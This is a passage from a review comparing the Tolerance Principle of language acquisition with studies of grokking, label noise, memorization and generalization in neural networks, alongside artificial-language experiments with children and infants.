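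In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) held the weight norm fixed throughout training. Their networks learned the rule at every value within the main range they tested, but each 10% increase in the norm roughly doubled the time this took. The norm therefore affected when the rule appeared more than whether it did. This is compatible with the efficiency theory, since an efficient circuit still produces larger logits than an inefficient one with the same norm. The effect changed in networks with a common component that rescales signals between layers, so it may not hold for standard transformers.

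It is uncertain how much of this applies outside arithmetic. According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), researchers have mostly produced grokking on other kinds of data by starting with unusually large weights. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) describes a data threshold below which language models only memorize, but defines it differently from Varma and colleagues. The sharp transition that Varma and colleagues describe depends on there being only two kinds of solution with nothing in between, and they expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies.

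### A rule and random facts in one network

Suppose a rule has exceptions and every example takes the same resources to memorize. The theory also suggests that a network could then use fewer resources by learning the rule and memorizing only the exceptions. This would require only that the number of rule-consistent examples exceed the critical dataset size, whatever the share of exceptions.

In practice, the capacity a network needs to learn both a rule and a list does not seem to be simply the sum of what each requires. When Huang and colleagues trained networks on modular addition together with a separate set of answers to memorize, the networks learned to add only once they were about 1,570 times larger than addition alone required, because memorizing had taken up capacity that the rule needed.

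The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues is simple enough for them to calculate how the two jobs interact. Each training example is a list of d random numbers, x, with a label of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − ε, the label follows a rule:

y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

The hidden vector w⋆ gives each of the d numbers a weight, and the label is the sign of the weighted sum. With probability ε, a coin flip decides the label instead. The training data doesn't mark which labels are random. Half the coin flips agree with the rule by chance, so only ε/2 of the labels are exceptions to it, or one in ten when ε = 0.2.

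Farné and colleagues measure two errors:

- The memorization error is the share of randomly labeled training examples to which the trained network gives the wrong label.
- The generalization error is the probability that the network's label for a new example differs from the rule's.

A network that followed the rule perfectly and ignored the random labels would have a generalization error of zero and a memorization error of 50%.

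The simplest network in the study has one weight for each of the d numbers, so the same weights have to serve both purposes. No strength of regularization (a penalty similar to weight decay) made both errors low at once. Much wider networks can do better because they have capacity to spare. In the limit of very large width, such a network labels an input by comparing it with every training example. Farné and colleagues show that the comparison can be written as

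K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ measures how similar two inputs are, from 0 for unrelated inputs to 1 for identical ones. The first term captures the rule and the second allows the network to memorize.

The two terms behave differently because random high-dimensional inputs are rarely similar. With 1,000 dimensions, ρ is typically about 0.03 for two different inputs, so ρ² is about 0.001. Both equal 1 when a training example is compared with itself. The network can therefore use the second term to correct its answer on one memorized example with almost no effect on new inputs. The small similarities in the first term, however, add up across thousands of examples that follow the same rule.

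As long as μ⋆ is above zero, a network with almost no regularization recalls every random label at any ε. How well it also learns the rule depends on the ratio of μ₁ to μ⋆. For one standard measure of error, Farné and colleagues found a ratio that combines perfect recall with the lowest generalization error this method can reach. This ratio is about 1.03 when ε is 0.1 and 0.44 when ε is 0.5, so the memorizing term should be larger relative to μ₁ when more labels are random.

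The model implies no sharp limit on ε for learning the rule. For any ε below 1, the generalization error approaches zero as the number of examples grows. With n examples and the same measure of error, it is approximately

√(π − 2(1 − ε)²) / (√2 π (1 − ε)) × √(d/n)

With more random labels, the network needs more data to learn the rule, but learning it never becomes impossible. The formula gives these amounts of data for a generalization error of 5%.

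| Random labels (ε) | Labels that contradict the rule | Examples needed per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | about 38 |
| 0.5 | 25% | about 210 |
| 0.9 | 45% | about 6,300 |

Under the Tolerance Principle, the share of exceptions that a rule can tolerate falls as the learner meets more items, but in this model it rises. The difference is partly because the model's exceptions are random, so they cancel out over many examples. Exceptions that all pulled in the same direction could distort the rule however much data there was.

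The model's sharp limits concern recall in the simplest network. With the same measure of error, that network can recall all the random labels only if the examples don't outnumber the dimensions.

In Farné and colleagues' image experiment, the four-layer network that recalled every car label had learned its own features. A two-layer network with random, untrained features failed to recall many of the labels when the researchers tuned it for the best performance on new animals. Training its features reduced the number of labels it missed, but it still missed some. The researchers do not know how training the features helps, or whether the four-layer network did better because of its extra layers.

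### When the minority leaves almost no trace

A language model has limited capacity, and most sets of facts make up only a small part of its training text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that a model memorizes almost none of this minority material when its share of the text is below a threshold. This threshold is a minimum, whereas Yang's limit on exceptions is a maximum.

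Researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. They mixed these with ordinary web text and trained language models of different sizes from scratch. To test recall, they had the models complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

A model with 70 million weights, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% or less of the text. Its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero until biographies made up more than 30% of the text, and reached 80% when they made up 40%.

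With biographies at 20% of the text, Gu and colleagues kept training until the smaller model had seen each biography about 3,000 times and the larger one about 200 times, but both models still recalled almost none of them.

Gu and colleagues explain this by comparing training to packing a knapsack. A model has limited capacity, and its overall error is lowest when each unit of capacity goes where it reduces error most. The first units used for web text reduce error a lot, and later ones reduce it less and less. Each unit used for biographies reduces error by the same amount, which depends on how often each fact appears. If that amount is smaller than the reduction from the last unit used for web text, the best allocation is to store none of the biographies. Once it is larger, further capacity goes to the biographies until the model has stored them all.

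If the error on web text falls with model size M as M^(−a), the critical share of biographies is proportional to

1 / (p × M^(a+1))

where p is how often each fact appears within the biographies. Larger models can therefore learn rarer facts. From the error on web text, Gu and colleagues predicted an exponent of 1.283, and in a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency they measured 1.152. Doubling the size of the model thus lowered the required frequency to somewhat less than half.

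The formula also implies that removing some biographies can raise accuracy, because each remaining one then appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-weight model. When they kept 56% of the biographies without changing the total share of biography text, accuracy rose from near zero to about 40%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was again near zero.

The biographies are not exceptions, since nothing in the web text contradicts them. But if scattered exceptions compete for capacity in the same way, a model would fail to store the rarest ones and probably apply the rule to them instead. A model can also fail to learn a second rule. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when the minority of the training data showed how to calculate the slope of a line between two points. These limits may matter less in fine-tuning, where a few thousand examples take up little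 of a large model's capacity.

The table compares these accounts with the Tolerance Principle.

| Account | What it counts | What is costly | Does repetition matter? | Is the change sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance Principle (Yang) | Exceptions among N distinct items | Time spent searching a list | No, only types count | Yes, the rule is productive or it is not |
| Critical dataset size (Varma and colleagues) | Distinct examples of a rule without exceptions, not a ratio | Larger weights for the same confidence | No, only new examples make memorizing costlier | Steep, with occasional partial generalization |
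| Rules-and-Facts model (Farné and colleagues) | Share of random labels, and examples per dimension | Extra data to find the rule, spare capacity to store the facts | The model has no repeated examples | No, the rule only takes more data to learn |
| Critical mixing ratio (Gu and colleagues) | Minority share of the training text | Capacity that could serve the majority | Yes, if it raises a fact's share of the text; longer training barely helps | Yes, from almost no recall to a large part of the facts |

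## Experiments on children, infants and adults

Natural languages may never reveal the exact limit on exceptions, so researchers have invented languages in which they choose the number of exceptions themselves.

### A plural marker for nine nouns

In *Testing the Tolerance Principle*, Schuler, Yang and Newport (2016) taught an invented language with nine nouns to 20 adults and 15 children aged five to eight (average seven and a half). In one version of the language, five nouns formed the plural with "ka" and the other four each had their own marker, such as "po" or "tay". In the other, three took "ka" and six had their own markers. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1 exceptions, so "ka" should be productive only in the first version.

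Participants saw pictures of one or more objects and repeated 72 sentences describing them. They then saw new objects with unfamiliar names and had to produce the plurals, as in Berko's wug test.

| | Five nouns with "ka", four exceptions | Three nouns with "ka", six exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| "Ka" as a share of plural sentences heard | 75% | 58.3% |
| Children's use of "ka" with new nouns | 91.7% | 16.9% |
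| Adults' use of "ka" with new nouns | 65.0% | 51.7% |

The children's individual results were split even more sharply than the averages. Six of the seven children who learned the first version used "ka" every time, but only one of the eight who learned the second version did. Without that child, the average for the second version would be about 5%. Children in this group most often added no marker, as the children in Berko's study did when they left "tass" unchanged.

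These results rule out the idea that children simply adopt the most common marker, because "ka" was the most common in both versions. They do not rule out a majority requirement, since five of nine nouns is a majority and three is not. Schuler and colleagues also did not test five exceptions, the smallest number over the limit.

The results also fit Yang's formula better than his explanation for it. The nouns with "ka" were the most frequent, which makes a rule slower. Under Zipf's law, a rule with four exceptions would take 3.7 steps on average, compared with 3.2 for a full list. Yang acknowledges that the children formed a rule even though a full list would have been faster.

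### Exceptions that behave alike

*Productivity depends on communicative intention and accessibility, not thresholds* (Hernandez, Floyd and Goldberg, 2019) explains the same results without a threshold. It proposes that speakers use the most suitable form they can recall, and that competing forms interfere with recall. "Ka" had more examples and less competition in the first version of the language, so this theory also predicts that children would use it more.

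To test the two theories against each other, the researchers taught two small languages to 32 children aged four to six. A puppet called Mr. Chicken named animals or crayons, adding an invented word after each name. In one language, the children heard "po" with three of nine items and nothing about the other six. Under the Sufficiency Principle, children need at least five examples out of nine to form a rule, but 29 of the 32 used "po" with new items both times they were asked.

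Yang could answer this as he answered Goldberg's "pre-Watergate" objection, by saying that a word counts only after the learner has heard it in the relevant form. The children would then have had three items and no exceptions, which is enough for a rule. Hernandez and colleagues argue that a rule about only three items should not extend to the other six. But on Yang's account, the -ed rule also extends to verbs the learner has not yet heard in the past tense.

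The second language is harder for Yang to explain. Five items took one marker and four took another, so the exceptions were within the limit. The exceptions all took the same marker, unlike those in Schuler and colleagues' experiment. Of the 31 children who completed this part, 14 used the more common marker both times, five used the less common one both times, and 12 used each once. The more common marker appeared in about 65% of answers, far below the 91.7% for "ka".

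These exceptions all took the same marker, but nothing about an animal or crayon indicated which marker it took, so the children could not form a separate rule for them. If the result is right, four exceptions that share a marker can weaken a rule more than four that each take a different one, and the number of exceptions is not enough to predict whether the rule will be productive.

However, two answers per child are not enough to tell who had a rule, since a child choosing between the markers at random would give the same answer twice half the time. The children had also heard each item with its marker only once before their first answer, so some may not have remembered which items took which marker. Yang's limit applies to the items a child has learned.

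### What infants look at

Koulaguina and Shi (2019), in *Rule Generalization from Inconsistent Input in Early Infancy*, tested 14-month-olds, who are too young to complete sentences on request. The infants listened to sentences in an unfamiliar language, some of which followed an invented word-order rule. They generalized the rule when eight of ten sentences followed it, but not when eight of 16 did. Both groups heard the same number of rule-consistent sentences, so a lack of examples does not explain the second group's failure. But two exceptions are far below the limit for ten sentences, and eight are far above the limit for 16, so the results would also fit many other thresholds.

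Shi and Emond (2023), in *The threshold of rule productivity in infants*, tested exception counts much closer to the predicted limit of 5.77 for 16 sentences. They played Russian sentences to 48 infants who were not learning Russian. Half heard 11 rule-consistent sentences and five exceptions, and the other half heard ten and six.

A rule-consistent example was a three-word sentence followed by a reordered version. For instance, "Dozhd' zalil cherdak" ("Rain flooded the attic") was followed by "Zalil dozhd' cherdak", with the first two words switched. Some infants in each group instead heard versions with the last two words switched. The exceptions were sentences that the infants heard only in their original order, so they resembled verbs like "donate", which can't be reordered the way "give money to them" becomes "give them money", more than irregular forms like "went".

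The infants heard all the sentences four times in about seven minutes while they played with toys. Each then sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen. When the infant looked at the screen, a moving pattern appeared and a new sentence played, reordered by either the familiar rule or the other one. The trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds, or after 21 seconds.

In this task, infants who have learned a rule tend to look longer when they hear something that breaks it. Longer looking for the unfamiliar rule therefore suggests that they recognized the familiar rule in a sentence they had never heard. Different infants learned different rules, so a general preference for one word order could not explain the result. Parents wore headphones playing music so that they could not hear the sentences and influence the infants.

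Infants who had heard five exceptions looked 2.3 seconds longer per trial for the unfamiliar rule. Those who had heard six looked 0.54 seconds longer, which was not significantly different from zero. Shi and Emond combined these results with three earlier experiments that used the same method.

| Rule-consistent sentences | Exceptions | Predicted limit | Extra looking time for the unfamiliar rule |
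|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4.34 | 1.87 seconds |
| 8 | 2 | 4.34 | 1.64 seconds |
| 11 | 5 | 5.77 | 2.30 seconds |
| 10 | 6 | 5.77 | 0.54 seconds |
| 8 | 8 | 5.77 | −0.47 seconds |

The averages fall into two groups on either side of the limit, as the Tolerance Principle predicts, but the direct comparison between five and six exceptions is weak evidence. The difference was statistically significant only in a one-sided test in the predicted direction (p = 0.04); a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The data were also only about twice as likely under the predicted difference as under no difference.

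The infants who heard six exceptions may also have learned something. Their results varied enough that the true average for such infants could plausibly be anywhere between −0.6 and 1.7 seconds. That range includes 1.64 seconds, the average for the group that heard two exceptions, which Shi and Emond count as having learned the rule.

They also compared two descriptions of looking time across all 96 infants in the five experiments. In one, looking time rose steadily with the share of rule-consistent sentences, and in the other it jumped once at the predicted limit. The jump explained 6.8% of the variation between infants, and the steady rise explained 3.2%. When they included both in one analysis, the steady rise added nothing, and the jump fell just short of statistical significance. These results favor a sharp change over a straight line, but a steep curve might fit just as well.

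The prediction also assumes that the infants took in every sentence. An infant who missed one of the six exceptions would have taken in five exceptions among 15 sentences. That is within the limit of 5.5, so the infant should have learned the rule. The infants looked toward the screens for only about a quarter of the training time, although they could hear the sentences throughout. Even if they took in every sentence, it is unclear how they could tell 10 out of 16 from 11 out of 16. Yang regards this as a fair question, but notes that even ants seem to have some way of counting.

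### Whether the limit depends on the number of items

Shi and Emond's results count against the idea that infants learn a rule whenever most examples follow it, because the infants showed no sign of learning a rule that ten of 16 sentences followed. A fixed limit of 32% exceptions, regardless of the number of items, could still explain all the infant results. Infants in Shi and Emond's study generalized with 31% exceptions. Shi and Emond also describe an experiment by Rebecca Gómez and Laura Lakusta in which 12-month-olds learned a pattern with four exceptions among 24 examples (17%), but not with eight (33%).

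That limit would not fit Schuler and colleagues' results, since the children in their study formed a rule when four of nine nouns (44%) were exceptions. The Tolerance Principle fits both sets of results because the share of exceptions it allows falls from 46% for nine items to 36% for 16 and 31% for 24. This is the best experimental evidence that learners tolerate a smaller share of exceptions as the number of items grows. But it compares schoolchildren's answers with infants' looking times, and the two groups were learning different kinds of rules.

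None of these experiments changed only the number of items while keeping the share of exceptions constant, which would be a better test. With 40% exceptions, learners should form a rule from ten items, where four exceptions are within the limit of 4.3, but not from 20 items, where eight exceptions exceed the limit of 6.7.

### Sharp or gradual learning

The adults in Schuler and colleagues' study showed no clear threshold. They used "ka" about as often as they had heard it, a pattern psychologists call probability matching, and the difference between the two versions of the language was not statistically significant. Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport had earlier found the same difference between age groups with a language whose grammar varied unpredictably. Adults reproduced the proportions they heard, while children used the most common form almost all the time. In a later study by Austin,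 Schuler and colleagues (2022), five- and six-year-olds favored the most common form more strongly than seven- and eight-year-olds did.

An exceptional word always breaks the pattern, but when variation is unpredictable, the same word may follow the pattern on one occasion and break it on another. In Schuler and colleagues' language, each noun always took the same marker, and children who heard "ka" in 58% of plural sentences rarely used it with new nouns. The children in Hudson Kam and Newport's study, who heard unpredictable variation, adopted the most common form. Children therefore seem to respond differently to a word that consistently breaks a rule than to a form that varies unpredictably.

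Kapatsinski's case for gradual productivity rests partly on an artificial-language experiment in which adults' average scores were intermediate. But an average of 50% could mean that everyone used a form half the time, or that half the participants always used it and the rest never did. Other evidence comes from studies of native languages, cited by Shi and Emond, in which adults' treatment of invented words followed the proportions in their vocabulary. These include studies of Dutch consonants and Hungarian vowels.

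Yang nevertheless maintains that the Tolerance Principle applies to adults. He points out that people learning English as a second language, like children, overextend patterns like "gave the museum a painting" and later stop doing so. If he is right, the adult experiments need another explanation. Schuler and colleagues suggest that adults may match proportions only when there are few items to keep track of. Hudson Kam and Newport found that adults behaved more like children when the forms became numerous and complex. Adults may also need fairly regular input before they make a language more regular, since the 80 English-speaking adults in *Systematic languages are easier to learn* (2025) did so only when the input was already highly regular.

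Children's everyday mistakes give the strongest evidence that some patterns are not productive at all. Yang cites a study of 20,000 past-tense forms in which children added -ed to irregular verbs 8–10% of the time but extended irregular patterns to other verbs, as in "brang", only 0.2% of the time. If productivity were gradual, one might expect more mistakes like "brang", because some irregular patterns cover several common verbs.

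In a 2022 article, the linguist Hans-Olav Enger disputed this contrast, arguing that irregular patterns do spread and citing doublets such as "dived" and "dove". Yang replies that children learn "dove" from adults rather than inventing it, and that such forms have historical causes. With the linguist Don Ringe, he calculated that the pattern in "stick–stuck" and "dig–dug" was productive in early modern English, when "sung" and "rung" were also common past tenses. After "sang" and "rang" replaced them, the pattern had too many exceptions to stay productive, and newer verbs such as "wing" and "rig" took -ed. This reconstruction depends on historical texts, which may not match what children of the time heard.

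Enger also described minority patterns that have spread in Norwegian dialects. Yang replied that a minority pattern can be productive within a smaller class of words, and that Enger never calculated whether his examples exceed the limit. Without those calculations, the examples do not refute the principle, but Yang has not shown that the principle can explain them either.

### Types and tokens

Koulaguina and Shi found that repeating individual sentences did not affect whether infants generalized, which is consistent with Yang's assumption that only types matter. The children in Schuler and colleagues' study also rejected a marker that appeared in most of the plural sentences they heard but with only three of the nine nouns.

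In contrast, Jarosz and colleagues (2025), in *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, found that repetition helps adults generalize. In three experiments, participants learned an artificial language and had to memorize which plural form each noun took. They learned faster and used a form with new nouns more often when more nouns took that form and, independently, when they heard those nouns more times. Two gradual-learning computer models produced similar trends.

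The effects of type and token frequency are often difficult to separate. If all words are equally common, a plural marker that applies to more words is also heard more often. Elsner and Smith, who combined a human experiment with neural network simulations, suggest that the number of types may matter only as a proxy for the number of tokens. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, argues that both are indispensable because tokens measure a learner's experience with a particular form, while types measure the variety of contexts in which it occurs.

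Yang accepts that repetition can have an indirect effect, because children are more likely to learn words they hear often. Suppose a language has ten nouns, five of them regular and five exceptions. Five exceptions exceed the limit of 4.3, so a child who knows all ten nouns should not form a rule. But if the regular nouns come up more often, another child might learn all five of them and only four of the exceptions. The limit for nine nouns is 4.1, so that child should form the rule.

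An effect of repetition therefore contradicts the Tolerance Principle only if the learners already know all the words. To check this, Yang recommends testing which words each child has learned and calculating a separate limit for that child.

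## Arithmetic networks trained on partly wrong answers

Researchers can check a neural network's answer to every example in its training set, whereas they cannot always tell which words a child has learned. They also control how many exceptions the set contains. In arithmetic experiments, they usually create exceptions by replacing some training answers with random ones. This is called label noise, and the noise fraction is the share of answers replaced.

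In an appendix to their paper on grokking, Power and colleagues gave as many as 3,000 training equations answers that belonged to other equations. Up to 1,000 wrong answers made little difference, but with more than that, the networks needed to train on a larger part of the table to learn the rule. All the networks, including those that learned the rule, memorized their wrong answers.

### Why modular addition makes a clean test

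The rule for modular addition is exact, so it is clear which training answers are exceptions, whereas people might disagree about a borderline request to a chat assistant. Random wrong answers are scattered exceptions, since nothing about 5 and 9 indicates that the training set gives their sum as 60. Researchers also know what the general solution looks like inside a network, so they can look for it directly.

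In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues used these advantages to map how networks respond to label noise. Their main network adds numbers modulo 97 and has 500 neurons between its input and output. Each neuron has three sets of 97 weights, one set each for the possible first numbers, second numbers and answers.

When the network has learned the rule, each of these sets of weights forms a wave that rises and falls at regular intervals from 0 to 96. Given the numbers m and n, a neuron adds the two matching weights and squares the result, which produces a term that depends only on m + n. A neuron whose waves have frequency f thereby adds to the score of each possible answer q an amount proportional to

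cos(2πf(m + n − q)/97)

If q is the right answer, m + n − q is either 0 or 97, and the expression equals 1 for every neuron. If q is wrong, the expression is positive for some frequencies and negative for others, so the contributions largely cancel out. Squaring also produces other terms, but these cancel out across many neurons.

Memorizing a random answer requires no such waves, so Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron was. They split its weights into waves of every frequency, with strengths a₁, a₂ and so on, and calculated

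(a₁⁴ + a₂⁴ + …) / (a₁² + a₂² + …)²

The result is 1/97 if all frequencies are equally strong and much higher if one of them dominates.

### One training set, several outcomes

Doshi and colleagues trained networks on 10% to 90% of the table, with 0% to 90% of the training answers corrupted. They sorted the results into phases, a term from physics.

| Phase | Unseen equations | Wrong answers in the training set |
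|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Right | Memorized |
| Partial inversion | Right | Some memorized, the rest overridden |
| Full inversion | Right | Overridden |
| Memorization | Wrong | Memorized |
| Forgetting or confusion | Wrong | Not all memorized |

A network shows "inversion" when it does better on unseen equations than on its own training set. It gives the right answer where the training set contains a wrong one. This is overgeneralization, though here people want the rule's answer.

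In their main example, Doshi and colleagues trained on half the table, or about 4,705 equations. They gave random answers to 35% of these, which left about 1,630 wrong answers and 3,075 right ones. They then changed only the strength of weight decay.

- Without weight decay, the network memorized the wrong answers and also answered nearly all the unseen equations correctly.
- At a strength of 5, it still knew the rule but memorized only some of the wrong answers.
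- At a strength of 15, it overrode the wrong answers. Its accuracy was about 65% on the training set and 100% on unseen equations.
- At a strength of 20, it learned the rule but then lost it, as its weights shrank toward zero.

The ratio of right to wrong answers was the same each time, so it cannot explain the differences. The differences fit the theory of circuit efficiency, since memorizing each exception takes extra weight and stronger weight decay penalizes that weight more. However, these weight decay strengths are extreme. At the learning rate in this experiment, a strength of 15 removes 15% of every weight at each step.

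Networks that trained on a larger part of the table tolerated a larger noise fraction, and with plenty of data they overrode some of the wrong answers even without weight decay. Doshi and colleagues attribute this to the greater number of right answers. The Tolerance Principle, by contrast, predicts that the tolerable fraction of exceptions shrinks as the number of examples grows.

The border between memorizing and overriding is unreliable at low noise. Doshi and colleagues count a network as in coexistence if it reproduces at least 90% of its training answers and gets at least 90% of the unseen equations right. At 5% noise, a network that overrode every wrong answer would still reproduce 95% of the training set and could pass both tests. This problem does not affect the example with 35% noise.

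They found similar phases with modular multiplication and with transformers, although transformers needed weight decay to override all the wrong answers. Weight decay also made a handwritten-digit classifier override wrong labels.

### Separating the memorizing neurons

Doshi and colleagues tested whether different neurons held the rule and the exceptions by removing neurons one at a time from the network trained without weight decay. When they removed the least periodic neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong answers but still answered the unseen equations correctly. When they removed the most periodic neurons first, it lost the rule before the exceptions and kept reproducing the wrong answers. The periodic neurons therefore computed sums, while the others stored exceptions.

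Removing periodic neurons also made the network with a weight decay of 5, which had memorized only some of the wrong answers, reproduce more of them. The network had apparently stored these exceptions all along, but the rule had outweighed them.

The scores the networks gave each possible answer support this explanation. For an equation with a wrong training answer, both the wrong answer and the right one scored well above the rest. The wrong answer scored higher without weight decay, the two scored about the same at a weight decay strength of 5, and the right answer scored much higher at 15. A network can therefore compute the rule's answer to an equation even when it outputs the exception.

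A network can also keep memorized exceptions that it no longer outputs. In some networks, batch normalization, a common component that rescales the signals from each neuron, amplified the periodic neurons and weakened the others. These networks therefore overrode the wrong answers without removing the neurons that had memorized them.

### Networks that tolerate much less noise

Other networks lost the rule at far lower noise fractions. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks of 256 neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. Accuracy on unseen equations fell steadily as the noise fraction rose.

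| Noise fraction | Accuracy on unseen equations |
|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% |
| 5% | 92.7% |
| 10% | 55.2% |
| 15% | 20.7% |
| 20% | 5.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% |

Each figure is an average over 15 networks that differed only in their random starting point and data split. Individual results were close to the averages, typically differing by about three percentage points at 10%, for example. The networks therefore seem to have partially learned the rule, which few of the children in Schuler and colleagues' experiment did.

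Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, trained a network of 2,000 neurons on 80% of the table for addition modulo 113, with a noise fraction of 10%. Without weight decay, the network memorized the whole training set and got none of the unseen equations right. With a little weight decay, it learned both the rule and the exceptions. With five times as much, it learned the rule and applied it even to the exceptions. With ten times as much, it learned nothing.

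Doshi and colleagues' main network learned the rule without weight decay at a noise fraction of 35%, whereas this one failed at 10%. One likely reason is the measure of error. Doshi and colleagues mostly used squared error, while Swaroop, like Wang and colleagues, used cross-entropy, the usual measure for language models. When Doshi and colleagues switched to cross-entropy, their networks tolerated less noise and needed more regularization to learn the rule. But the three studies also differ in network size and in the function each neuron applies to its input, and Swaroop's networks had much less data. No experiment has separated all these influences.

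### Which answers a network memorizes first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, with some of the answers wrong. In the first stage of training, accuracy rose slightly earlier on the wrong answers than on the right ones, even though the right answers follow a common rule. The gap was larger when fewer answers were wrong.

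Wang and colleagues explain this by counting how often learning one training equation reduces the error on others. Early in training, a step that links the number 3 with the answer 7 reduces the error on every equation that contains a 3 and has 7 as its answer. Among correct equations that begin with 3, only 3 + 4 has that answer. But random answers repeat, so the training set might also give 7 as the answer to 3 + 20.

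On a full table, each wrong equation has on average about two partners, which are other equations with the same answer and one of the same numbers in the same position. For a right equation, the average is about twice the noise fraction, or 0.2 partners when 10% of the answers are wrong. The difference shrinks as the noise fraction rises, which matches Liu and Lu's observation about the gap.

Liu and Lu also report the effect with handwritten digits, but those figures do not show memorization. After one pass through a training set with 5% wrong labels, their network gave the assigned wrong label to 10.9% of the mislabeled images and the right label to 2.9% of the correctly labeled ones. A network that recognized only 2.9% of the images would match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance if those labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits. By the second pass, the network was far more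 accurate on the correctly labeled images.

The effect is therefore best established for arithmetic. Liu and Lu expect it to weaken or disappear when a network trains on small batches of examples instead of the whole set at once. The head start is also brief, because the networks soon memorized both kinds of answer. Those that learned the rule did so much later.

### A rule hidden behind memorized answers

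Liu and Lu trained their networks for 200,000 passes, with up to 80% of the answers wrong. At 80%, the training set contained about 5,108 wrong answers and only 1,277 right ones. The networks answered unseen equations poorly, which, taken alone, would suggest that they had memorized the training answers without learning a rule.

Liu and Lu looked for a hidden rule by applying a frequency filter to the network's weights. For each neuron, they found the strongest frequency in the weights for the possible answers, kept that frequency in all three sets of the neuron's weights, and deleted everything else. Without further training, the filtered network answered nearly all the unseen equations correctly. A network built from the deleted parts could still reproduce many of the wrong answers but did poorly on new equations.

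Swaroop had already obtained a similar result by replacing the weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and timing. At a noise fraction of 30%, this raised accuracy on unseen equations from 0.4% to 95.8%. It also worked early in training, when the networks had just memorized their training sets and got almost no unseen equations right. At that stage, networks trained without noise scored 85% after the replacement, which means their weights already contained much of the rule before grokking raised their accuracy.

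Both methods rely on knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves, so the researchers may have supplied the rule themselves. Swaroop checked this by applying the procedure to random weights, and the result was no better than guessing. The necessary relationship between the waves in each neuron must therefore have come from training. Liu and Lu ran a check without a filter. After training, they changed the function that each neuron applies to its input, and the networks reproduced fewer wrong answers while doing at least as well as before on unseen equations.

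The rule is harder to recover without knowing about the waves. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by how strongly each could affect the output and kept only the strongest. This improved accuracy on unseen equations, mainly at low noise, but much less than the filter did. Ranking the neurons by periodicity worked about equally well. They conclude that the rule is spread across many neurons that also help to memorize exceptions, whereas Doshi and colleagues found a clearer division between the two roles.

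The filter helped less with a transformer. Before filtering, the transformer reproduced all the wrong answers in its training data and got 76.8% of unseen equations right. After filtering, it reproduced 36.8% of them and got 87.8% of unseen equations right.

Hidden knowledge of this kind also occurs outside arithmetic. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on partly random labels until most of the classifiers had memorized nearly all the labels. They then ignored each classifier's own answers and identified new images by comparing its internal signals for them with its signals for each group of training images that shared a label. Although many of these labels were wrong, this method was more accurate than the classifier's own answers in all but one case. For one network that classified pictures of clothing,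 accuracy nearly tripled. Some of the gain may come from the method itself, because pooling many images partly cancels out random errors.

### How the noise compares with the Tolerance Principle

The Tolerance Principle allows at most N/ln N exceptions among N items. For half of the 12,769 equations modulo 113, or about 6,385, the limit is 728 exceptions, or 11%. Liu and Lu's noisiest training sets contained seven times as many exceptions.

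| Training set | Most exceptions allowed | Wrong answers | Result on unseen equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop, 2,823 equations | 355 | about 140 | 93% right |
| Swaroop, 2,823 equations | 355 | about 280 | 55% right |
| Swaroop, 2,823 equations | 355 | about 420 | 21% right |
| Wang and colleagues, 10,215 equations, no weight decay | 1,106 | about 1,010 | None right |
| Wang and colleagues, same data, slight weight decay | 1,106 | about 1,010 | Nearly all right |
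| Doshi and colleagues, 4,705 equations, no weight decay | 556 | about 1,630 | Nearly all right |
| Liu and Lu, 6,385 equations | 728 | about 5,110 | Nearly all right, but only after filtering |

The limit was wrong in both directions. Doshi and colleagues' network learned the rule with three times as many exceptions as the limit allows, while Wang and colleagues' network without weight decay failed to learn it with slightly fewer than the limit. Swaroop's results come closest to the principle. The limit there is 12.6% noise, and accuracy fell below half between 10% and 15%. But the drop was gradual and had already begun at 5%.

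Whether this counts against the principle depends on how widely it is meant to apply. According to *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Yang holds that it covers any learning in which a learner must generalize a rule despite exceptions. The networks' results contradict that broad claim but not a narrower one about children, whose learning might differ from the networks' for several reasons.

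The most obvious explanation is that random wrong answers don't form a consistent rule that could compete with the correct one. At a noise fraction of 80%, the right answer to a given sum appears in 20% of the equations for that sum, while each of the 112 wrong answers appears in only about 0.7%. The right answer is 28 times as common as any single wrong one. The errors point in every direction and largely cancel out, as in Farné and colleagues' model.

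It makes a large difference whether the wrong answers follow a rule of their own. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave 59% of its probability to the correct solution and the rest to all the possible errors combined. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would have given the correct solution 50%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model generally showed no preference for the correct solution.

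The contrast was greater when 80% of the solutions were wrong. With random errors, models gave the correct solution 36% of the probability, though it made up only 20% of the data. With a consistent false rule, they preferred the false solution in 90% of comparisons. Models trained on 80% wrong answers can therefore learn either the true rule or a false one, depending on whether the wrong answers agree with each other.

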